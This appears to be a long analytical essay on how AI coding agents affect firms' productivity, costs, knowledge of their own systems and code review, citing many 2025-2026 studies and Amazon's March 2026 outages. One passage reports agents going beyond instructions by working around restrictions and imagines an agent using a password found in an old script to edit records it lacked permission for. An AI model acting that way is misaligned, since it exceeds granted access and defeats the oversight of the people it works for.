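This was close to an ideal customer, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44 per cent in newer repositories. In those started before 2022, the increase was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. The gain on an old billing system would presumably be closer to 12 per cent.

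Agents are cheap enough that small gains may pay for them. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool. At that price, a firm whose programmers cost $15,000 a month each would break even if agents helped them finish about 6 per cent more software. Chen and Stratton's results are compatible with anything from no gain to a 12 per cent gain, so the average firm may be making or losing a little money on its agents. But a manager who expects a gain like the one the company reported has a strong productivity motive, even if their own firm won't achieve it.

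### What happened to the 19 per cent slowdown

A well-known trial from early 2025 seemed to show that AI made programmers slower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or barred AI on each task that 16 experienced open-source developers worked on. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers thought it was speeding them up.

That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original group took 18 per cent less time and the newcomers 4 per cent less, though both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the real gains were larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one developer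 finished none of the tasks in which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the reluctance.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed these results and found a speedup of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would help a lot. This supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks would have raised the average, but doesn't suggest that they would have raised it enormously.

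Programmers report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the gain in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The figures can differ because people use AI for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth the time, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small set of data. METR's own staff, who knew that the trial's participants had overestimated their gains, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with an agent and estimated that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but it treats this as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

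Agents have improved since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, the month after Opus 4.6 came out, so they may understate what agents can now do for a firm.

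Progress has been uneven, however. The title of METR's latest capability review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A computer can check whether a discount is calculated as specified, but someone has to judge whether the specification covers every kind of customer. Better agents will ease the review bottleneck if their code needs less checking, but worsen it if they mainly write more code.

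### Planning around an agent

Managers may also want agents because they expect steadier costs and schedules. The evidence on whether agents deliver this is mostly indirect, because studies of output focus on averages.

Agents provide much of the visibility that Jack Munson lacked at SDC, because they leave logs. They also don't resign, they follow instructions much more readily than Taylor's machinists did, and a firm can run as many copies as it will pay for. A study by He and colleagues used the logs to determine when each developer first used AI and how many lines it wrote for them each month. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects firms to use such logs as evidence for later decisions and to turn their engineering guidelines into directives that agents carry out.

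The amount of code written was a poor measure of progress at SDC, and it is a worse one when a developer can write 17 times as many lines but put out only 1.3 times as many releases.

An agent may also succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, this was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but a manager still has to find out which tasks they will fail.

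Running the agent again helps with the mixed group. If it succeeds half the time, three independent attempts give a seven in eight chance of at least one success, at three times the cost. But then someone has to pick out the successful attempt. METR chooses tasks that a computer can score, but in a billing system with some unwritten rules, a programmer may have to read all three versions, which lengthens the review queue.

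METR also warns that real work is messier than its benchmark tasks, which it compares to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates derived from METR's benchmark imply tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These comparisons concern research at AI companies, so the ratios may not apply to business software, but they are still a good reason not to base a project's schedule on a benchmark.

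A large workforce can produce steady output even if each worker's output varies, as with the 120 stocking knitters whose slow weeks cancelled out. The errors of copies of one model may not cancel out in this way. If one copy gets a tax rule wrong, the others probably will too, and if the supplier changes the model, every copy may behave differently the next day.

Costs have not been steady either. The company that He and colleagues studied spent $42 per developer on its main AI tool in July 2025 and $856 nine months later, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. The company had chosen not to limit spending and may have thought the money well spent. After it set its target, changes written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than similar changes by the same people.

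A manager also needs agents to stay within their instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published reports of agents that had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We can't tell from these reports how often agents do this at ordinary firms, which use them for more routine work.

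Suppose an agent has to correct an invoice but lacks permission to edit customer records. Most programmers would ask for access, but the agent might use a password it finds in an old script. Discipline, the third part of managerial control in Edwards's scheme, has no obvious equivalent for agents, since the threat of dismissal does not deter them. The firm can restrict what its agents can access and have someone watch the logs, but both take up some of the time that the agents were supposed to save.

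### A new dependence on suppliers

So far, firms that buy AI coding tools still rely on experienced programmers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff, but the number of engineers could have fallen by as much as 13.8 per cent.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinationals that already had contracts with GitHub when it launched its Copilot assistant for large firms in January 2023. Each contract came up for review on a schedule that predated Copilot, and firms with an early review tended to buy Copilot early, so adoption dates depended partly on something unrelated to hiring plans. Within a year, Copilot cut these firms' hiring of technical staff by 29 per cent, with no increase in departures and no change in technical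 headcount. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent. Firms still hired experienced engineers, but chose people with about 1.3 more years of experience and filled a larger share of the posts internally.

These firms are hiring fewer cheap workers and relying on people who already know the company, contrary to Babbage's advice. That is an odd choice for a firm that wants to stop depending on experts, but it may have had no alternative, because Copilot could not do the experts' work. The data end in June 2025, before most of these firms could have used today's agents. If the pattern lasts, fewer juniors will become experts, and the remaining experts will be harder to replace. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that the number of coders in the United States was still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT.

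Programmers now spend more of their time managing AI. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 82 per cent reported spending less time writing code. Part of that time went to what the paper calls "supervisory engineering work", which means telling the AI what to do, judging the result and correcting it. Engineers felt more productive but found it harder to concentrate. Braverman divides work between managers who direct it and workers who carry it out, but these engineers take direction from managers and also direct a machine.

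Firms are coming to depend on their AI suppliers. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied were labelled as created by AI. Staff would dislike going back to working without AI. One developer in METR's follow-up compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The median respondent to METR's survey would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep the tools for a month.

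Suppose the billing firm replaces one of its three programmers, who costs $150,000 a year, with an agent that costs $120,000. To switch back, it would have to pay a new programmer the same salary and spend another $60,000 while that person learned the system. Over three years that averages $170,000 a year, so a sole supplier could raise its price by almost $50,000 before the firm gave up the agent. The original programmer's knowledge of the system had earned her about that much more than she could have made elsewhere, so the supplier would have about as much bargaining power over the firm as she did.

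Competition limits how much a supplier can charge. If a rival sells an equally good agent for $120,000 and switching costs $15,000, the first supplier can charge at most $135,000 over the same three years. Copilot had few rivals among large firms until mid-2025, but it has several now. Firms can switch: the company in He and colleagues' paper started using Claude Code around July 2025 and had dropped Cursor by February 2026. Switching takes longer at firms where lawyers, security staff and buyers must approve each new tool, and a firm that changes models has to learn which tasks the new one gets wrong. Competition also does not restore the knowledge the firm lost when its programmer left.

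Agents give managers some control over staff, because managers can see more of what programmers do and a junior's resignation matters less when an agent can write the same code. But most firms now depend on suppliers and still depend on experienced programmers, who do the reviewing that limits output. These programmers have a good deal of leverage as long as the firm waits for their approval. If the firm lets AI do the checking as well, it will depend less on them and more on a supplier and on code that perhaps nobody at the firm has read.

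## Who understands a system when agents write its code?

A firm can own all of a program's code and employ nobody who understands it. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, describes how this happened to a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One team had written the compiler and another set out to extend it. The second team was keen and had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and the first team's advice. Even so, several of its main proposals ignored facilities covered in those documents and added patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original team spotted the problems at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original team's guidance. After about ten years, the old structure was still visible but no longer useful.

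Naur, a Danish computer scientist, said the first team had a "theory" of its program. A programmer with such a theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how to fit in a new demand. In the billing system, this means knowing which discount rule a piece of code carries out, why the payments code checks for duplicates, and where a new student discount should go. Naur thought documents could never fully convey this knowledge. To fit in a new demand, a programmer has to notice that it resembles something the program already does, and people recognise such similarities as they recognise faces or tunes, without rules they could write down.

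According to Naur, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. If Naur is right, no planning office like Taylor's can collect everything that programmers know. Naur offers only a couple of cases as evidence, though Jack Munson came to much the same view after running SDC's factory. The argument also doesn't show that an agent could never hold such a theory, because language models recognise many similarities that nobody has given them as rules.

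### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Programmers have long used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that messy code causes later. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds two other kinds. Cognitive debt is the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Intent debt is a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents could consult. When the billing programmers add a check for duplicates and don't record why, they create intent debt. When the last person who remembers the reason leaves, the team has cognitive debt as well, and can't recover the reason by reading the files.

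Storey, a software engineering researcher, saw this in a student team that was building a product quickly with AI. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, because it can tidy code and write tests, but to increase the other two. People who accept an agent's code may skip the work of figuring out what it does, some of which they would have to do to write even messy code themselves.

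### What the experiments found

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people understand code they have just produced. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of Java by hand and produced another with an AI chat tool. For a third piece, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in all three, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and gave the participants a surprise test on finding them.

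| How the participant knew the code | Faults found | Seconds per fault found (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Produced it with AI | 80% | 41.6 |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 87.2 |

On these small tasks, the average writing time fell from almost 25 minutes to about 14 and a half with AI, and the search for faults took only half a minute longer. But participants missed 20 per cent of the faults in AI-assisted code and 11.5 per cent in their own, and the harm from one missed fault in a billing system can far outweigh the ten minutes saved. They did not test the AI's code more thoroughly to compensate. Those who copied the most from the AI, and from the task description into their prompts, were the slowest to find faults.

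The difference in speed between handwritten and AI-assisted code is only just statistically significant. Participants also found many of the faults in their own code by remembering the original. The test came in the same session, so the advantage of writing by hand might fade after a few months.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that edits code itself. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses. Half, chosen at random, used the agent, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well, even though the agent's users had started from better code.

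In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a skill that people could use elsewhere. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster, and afterwards scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. (The paper calls this 17 per cent, but it is 15 per cent of the available points.) The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

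How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four people had it write all the code, took about 19.5 minutes and scored 39 per cent on average. Seven asked it only about concepts, took about 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. If the difference came from the way they worked, the seven learned much more by spending about two and a half extra minutes. But they chose how to work, and the seven may have been more curious to begin with. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and had no commercial reason to want this result.

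All three experiments used models much weaker than today's. A better agent makes fewer mistakes for people to fix, so poor understanding does less harm, but people also get fewer chances to learn.

People can sometimes understand code they did not write. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers in Bangladesh build an application with their own AI tools, then asked them to explain or change part of it. Those who had written the critical code went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Two developers who had typed hardly anything were just as quick as those who had written the code, because their teams' shared instructions had made the agent use a familiar structure. Seniority did not explain who understood the code.

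### Putting it off

Programmers sometimes know that they don't understand the code and carry on anyway. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and "there is really no way to read it." Another said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," but felt unable to stop. These people know agents well, so ignorance of the risk can't explain why they carry on.

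The agents' code also had faults similar to those Naur described in the second compiler team's work. One interviewee complained that agents keep adding conditions to large blocks of code and avoid changing the existing structure, even when they wrote it themselves.

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly practitioners' articles, and found similar accounts of deadlines pushing programmers to accept code rather than understand it, and of reviewers checking a growing volume of code less deeply. Programmers had also used code review to learn about each other's work, so when they skim reviews they learn less and catch fewer faults. The sources show what people worry about, not how common the problem is. They are also not all independent, because interest peaked the month after Storey, a co-author of the paper, published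 a post on cognitive debt.

### Where the knowledge goes

Suppose the billing system has five modules and its programmers are Ana, Ben and Carla. Over an invented year, agents rewrite the discount and tax modules, and Ben resigns without being replaced. The table lists who could explain each module in Naur's sense.

| Module | Before | A year later | What remains of the lost knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
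| Customer records | Ana, Ben | Ana | Ana's knowledge |
| Invoices | Ana, Ben, Carla | Ana, Carla | Ana's and Carla's knowledge |
| Discounts | Ana, Carla | Nobody | Specifications, prompts and logs in the firm's files |
| Tax | Carla | Nobody | Whatever an agent can work out from the code |
| Payments | Ben | Nobody | Nothing |

The "before" column has nine names in total and covers every module. A year later there are three, covering two modules. Ben's resignation caused only half of the loss. The rest happened while Ana and Carla still worked there, approving code without forming a theory of it. Naur thought a program died when its team broke up, but in this example two modules die while the people who understood them are still employed. Customers keep getting their bills, so a manager who watches only output will see nothing wrong.

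The customer records now depend on Ana alone. A manager who bought agents to depend less on three programmers may become more dependent on one. One source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues describes work accumulating for the few people who know the system deeply and handle its security.

The discount module is the closest to Taylor's planning office, because the firm owns the files and keeps them no matter who resigns. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on two meetings of researchers and engineers, where participants from industry said they were putting more effort into keeping specifications, prompts and records of agents' steps alongside the code. Those records can be more detailed than anything the second compiler team had, but that team misunderstood the design despite having long written discussions of it. The files may also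 be poor. Latif and colleagues cite an analysis of 238 instruction files for agents, more than 99 per cent of which had at least one known kind of flaw.

The firm can still ask an agent about the tax module. The agent's supplier doesn't understand the firm's tax rules either, but it sells access to an agent that can work them out again from the code. If the firm stops paying or the supplier withdraws the model, the firm needs another agent or a programmer with time to read the code.

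Ben's knowledge of the payments module is gone. One of the agent builders whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. A person can ask a colleague why the code is written a certain way, but "the model has no way to ask." An agent's reasoning also disappears when its session ends unless someone saves the record, with "no forwarding address", as one source in the review put it. Losing this knowledge doesn't help managers, whether they want control or output.

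### Where the next experts come from

Ana probably learned the system by doing small jobs that a firm would now give to an agent. Firms that adopted Copilot have already cut junior hiring, and a firm can do this for years before it runs short of experts.

A firm that wants to keep ten experts, each of whom stays for ten years, has to replace one a year. If juniors need five years to become experts and half of them leave first, it must hire two juniors a year. A 40 per cent cut, about the size that Raymond and Dillon found, reduces this to 1.2 juniors a year, of whom 0.6 will become experts. The firm still has ten experts for the first five years, because the juniors it hired before the cut are still becoming experts. After ten years it has eight, and is losing another every two and a half years.

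A firm that foresees this might still not hire more juniors, since a competitor can poach the experts it trains. Agents may also be able to do an expert's work by the time a junior is fully trained. Given how fast agents have improved, it is reasonable to bet on this, but a firm that bets wrong will need another five years to train a replacement.

The juniors firms do hire may also learn less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, a stronger AI-related pattern in their practice records went with slower growth in skill. This was not true of users on the rosters of two elite contests. The study attributes the difference to AI-free tests, which admit people who use AI to practise better and keep out those who use it instead of practising. These are correlations, so people may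 have turned to AI because they were already improving slowly.

An employer can't easily tell the two groups apart by looking at finished work. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew little about web programming used the agent to produce code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but understood it less well. Only the questions revealed this difference. A junior's manager would also have to ask questions, which takes the time of someone who knows the answers. Open-source projects face a similar problem. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) studies Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and says in its subtitle that mentors now "matter more".

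### What agents give back

Storey claims that AI lets gaps in a team's understanding of its software grow faster and makes them harder to notice. Storey accepts that teams forgot how their software worked long before they had AI, and that programmers have always used libraries they did not fully grasp and copied answers from websites without understanding them. No single person has to understand a whole system, as long as the team collectively knows enough to change it safely.

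The billing firm was already vulnerable before it bought agents, because only Carla could explain the tax module and only Ben the payments module. An agent could have helped by describing the code and drafting the missing documents, with Carla and Ben correcting its mistakes. It could also have answered a new programmer's questions without taking up Ana's time. Many firms run old code whose programmers retired long ago. These firms have little understanding of their code left to lose, and agents make it much easier to rebuild that understanding.

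Agents can also guess reasons that nobody wrote down. Charging a customer twice is a common fault, so a good agent would probably work out what Ben's check was for. It would do worse with a discount that exists only because a salesperson once promised it to a particular customer. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues warns that in such cases an AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason".

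Others think programmers will no longer need to understand the code. One engineer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues compared agents to compilers. Programmers once checked the machine code that compilers produced, and most eventually stopped writing machine code. The engineer would keep a program's specifications and tests and have AI regenerate the rest when needed. About two thirds of the survey's respondents rated this approach effective.

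The comparison with compilers holds only if the specification is complete, because an agent fills any gaps with its own decisions. The firm can safely discard and regenerate the code if the specification and tests cover every discount, but if only Ana knows about one of them, the new version may leave it out and still pass every test. The firm would therefore still need people who understand what the system is for, though perhaps fewer who understand how it works.

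### How teams try to keep understanding

Storey wants teams to treat understanding as one of the things they deliver. In a walkthrough, for example, programmers explain code they did not write. A team can also have an agent rebuild a feature in a different way and learn from comparing the two versions. Tavantzis and colleagues collected other practices from their sources. Some teams don't accept a change until someone can explain it, and one programmer has the agent quiz its user first. Others limit each change to what a person can review in one sitting, or record the reason for a decision when they make it. One source suggests a quarterly audit in which two engineers have to explain each heavily changed file.

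These are mostly sensible ideas from people who have tried them, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for researchers to evaluate them in real teams. The agent builders surveyed by Lyu and colleagues gave one of their highest ratings, 84 per cent, to turning recurring knowledge into reusable instructions for agents. Only 54 per cent thought it effective to hand maintenance back to AI when people can't understand the code. Both figures reflect opinions rather than measured effectiveness.

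The experiments give only weak evidence that careful review helps people understand the code. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, people who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 78 per cent on the questions, while people who let changes through automatically scored 62 per cent. But the groups had only seven and six people, respectively, and the careful reviewers knew more to begin with. They still scored below the average for chatbot users, who had to put the code together themselves.

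Writing code by hand is the practice with the best evidence, because Oertel and colleagues assigned it at random. It is too slow for a whole system, but a firm could use it where mistakes would do the most harm. Several developers whom Latif and colleagues observed already handle login systems and data models themselves. At the billing firm, Carla might write the payments module and leave the invoice layout to an agent.

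Most of these practices use the time that agents were meant to save. The billing team's reviewers have 110 hours a month, enough to approve 110 changes at an hour each. If they also spend 15 minutes asking the author to explain each change, they can approve only 88, fewer than the 100 the team managed before it bought agents. A manager under pressure to show results will be tempted to drop the questions, because the consequences may not appear for years, when someone asks for a change that nobody can make.

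A manager could also use a record of who understands what to gain control. A careful manager could see from the table of five modules that someone needs to learn the payments module, while one worried about bargaining power could see that Ana is the person to make replaceable. Tavantzis and colleagues advise firms to measure understanding only for whole teams, because programmers may hide gaps in their knowledge if their own scores count against them. Programmers who fear being replaced also have a reason not to write down what they know.

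## Who can still judge whether a change is safe?

A programmer can understand a system and still be unable to stop a dangerous change to it. At the billing firm, Ana knows the invoices better than anyone, but if an agent's change to them reaches her late on a Friday with eleven others, she may not have time to read it. She also needs skill at finding faults in code that looks right, which takes practice. And if her manager can release the change without her approval, she may find a fault and still be unable to stop the release. Her manager has the authority to stop it but couldn't explain how an invoice adds tax. The same person needs the understanding, time, skill and authority, and a firm can lose any of these while keeping the others.

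### Twenty minutes a change

Time is the easiest to measure. Suppose a team writes 40 changes a week and its reviewers have 40 hours, so each change gets an hour. Then agents raise the number to 120. The reviewers can spend 20 minutes on each change, or read one in three fully and let the rest through. (They can also let changes pile up, as seems to have happened at many of the firms Chen and Stratton studied.)

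Suppose also that one change in 20 contains a dangerous fault, and that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of these faults in an hour but only 40 per cent in 20 minutes. The last row of the table assumes that the riskiest third of the changes contains five of the six faults.

| How the team reviews | Faults written | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 changes, an hour each | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 120 changes, 20 minutes each | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
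| 120 changes, an hour each for a random third | 6 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 120 changes, an hour each for the riskiest third | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Output has tripled, but the team misses nine times as many faults if it skims and eleven times as many if it picks changes at random. It does best by reading the riskiest third, but someone has to know which changes those are. A one-line change to a tax rule can do far more harm than a new layout for the invoice page. A team short of time therefore depends more on people who know the system, but cognitive debt makes them scarcer.

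All this assumes that agents make dangerous mistakes as often as people do. If only one in 200 of their changes had a dangerous mistake, 120 changes would contain 0.6 mistakes on average, and reviewers who skimmed them would miss 0.36, slightly fewer than the team missed before it had agents. Better agents could make hurried review safe enough, but they would also give reviewers very little practice at finding mistakes.

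### Practising for a failure that rarely comes

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Bainbridge explained why practice matters for people who supervise automated plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and they need to do something unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

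Watching does not maintain that skill. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced, because physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often, and operators need to know the process well to work out a response to a new fault. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, which their successors would not have.

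Code reviewers could lose their skill in the same way. A reviewer who reads 40 changes a week reads about 2,000 a year. If one change in 20 has a dangerous fault, the reviewer sees two a week and soon learns what they look like. If it is one in 2,000, the reviewer sees about one a year and has to recognise it among 1,999 harmless changes. Bainbridge's argument therefore implies that a firm can't rely on its reviewers to catch the faults that remain, which matters most where a single fault could be a disaster. Customers may still be better off. At the higher rate, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the faults lets 20 a year through, while at the lower rate a reviewer who catches none lets through only one. So the argument doesn't show that automation makes systems more dangerous overall.

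Reviewers have more time to decide than pilots do, because a code change can usually wait until the next day. Programmers lose that time when a fault takes down a live system and they have to repair it while customers' orders are failing.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. People who delegate work have fewer chances to look for evidence or consider other explanations. Even experts rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

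Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in. The passage is quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper. The billing firm could plant faults in a copy of its system and have programmers find them, but a manager who bought agents to save programmers' time may not want to spend that time on drills. The manager may also want the programmers to be more predictable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises specialists in how people work with machines for treating variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it.

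### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. During one, which lasted six hours, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what the Financial Times and CNBC learned from internal documents. A document for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the website's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Treadwell reportedly planned to require junior and mid-level staff to get AI-assisted changes signed off by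 more senior engineers.

Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. In December, its cloud division, AWS, had what GeekWire describes as a limited disruption to one service in one region. Amazon blamed an employee's error in setting access controls, not the AI coding tool involved. After the March outages, the newsletter Last Week in AWS complained that the remedy proposed for the December disruption, mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes, needed the people Amazon had been laying off.

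In a public statement, Amazon rejects much of this account of the March outages. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its own systems let an engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have. It has since updated its internal guidance.

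In its statement, Amazon also describes the incidents as separate and unrelated, and the meeting as a routine weekly one. It says that AWS was not involved, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. Amazon told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The company adds that other outlets kept repeating the Financial Times' claims about AI-written code after the newspaper had corrected some of them.

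Internal documents described by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV fit parts of both accounts. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost 120,000 orders, partly because of its AI assistant, Q. On 5 March, it lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many, after someone released a change without using the formal documentation and approval process. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the second did not.

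Treadwell then reportedly announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people had to review every change to these systems, and engineers had to document changes and run automated checks on them. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the rules applied whether or not an engineer used AI. But an engineer who did use AI on one of those systems would still have needed more approvals than before.

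The evidence doesn't establish that AI-written code caused the outages. Someone may have deleted the line because it was true and embarrassing, or because it was a mistake. We also don't know whether the layoffs left Amazon with too few reviewers. According to Roytburg, the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. To judge their effect, we would need the number of reviewers per change before and after the cuts. Large outages also happen without AI-written code. Hall (2026) points out in *AI code quality* that a major AWS outage in October 2025 began when a timing fault in ordinary automation erased the internet address of a database service.

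The Amazon case is better evidence about understanding and authority. The engineer who followed the outdated advice could act on it, but apparently did not know the system well enough to see that it was wrong. Braverman described an organisation that relies on written records instead of workers' memories, and here the record was out of date. A rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed the problem. Amazon already had an approval process on 5 March, but even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge can't stop a change that nobody submits for review.

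### Answering for code they know less well

Programmers usually remain responsible for code that an agent wrote. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Twenty-two described having less ownership or control of their technical work while still being responsible for it. One said developers still had to answer for the consequences of the code, "but you have way less control over it". In answer to another question, 63 people described AI making software harder to understand, control or maintain. The survey asked for difficult experiences, and most respondents came from a paid online platform, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. Thirteen people reported no difficult experience with AI.

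Most developers would like to keep the final say. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, and classified 1,535 answers from 448 people by the most autonomy each answer would allow. In 74 per cent, AI could do no more than produce work that took effect after a person approved it. Another 10 per cent would let AI go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and 16 per cent accepted full automation. One developer was wary of handing over code review because "marking my approval puts my name on it".

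Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, but accountability was not clearly related to whether they would let AI make the decisions. They were more willing to hand over decisions when a task felt more demanding, with the odds rising by 20 per cent for each standard deviation increase. If agents make review more demanding, reviewers may become more willing to give it up just as the firm needs it more. These are correlations from one company that is enthusiastic about AI. They also concern what developers want, which may differ from what they do, since a developer can insist on approving every change and then approve it without reading it.

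Before they give agents more freedom, developers want them to be reliable and want to see what they do and why. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 66 per cent of 175 answers mentioned the first and 35 per cent the second. Reliability would reduce the number of faults, while seeing what an agent did and why would help someone judge a particular change.

### Signatures, tests and standards

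Senior sign-off gives the decision to someone with skill and authority, but senior engineers have little time for it. If 90 of the team's 120 weekly changes need a senior engineer's approval, and its seniors have 15 hours for review, each change gets ten minutes. If two reviewers had to read all 120, as in Amazon's reported reset, the team's 40 hours of review time would also allow ten minutes per reading. Giving every change two hours of review would limit the team to 20 changes a week, half its output before it had agents. Treadwell called the reset "controlled friction", which is fair, since such a rule works largely by slowing people down. The rule makes most sense for a few critical systems. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, which treats Amazon's disputed sign-off rule as fact, recommends senior review for changes that affect areas such as revenue or legal compliance.

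Repeated approval also wears people down. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that people who repeatedly have to approve agents' actions start by doing a good job, then do an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Managers can make this worse by judging reviewers on how many reviews they complete, which gives reviewers a reason to approve quickly. Terkowitz lists review counts among the measures that Amazon has used and considers flawed.

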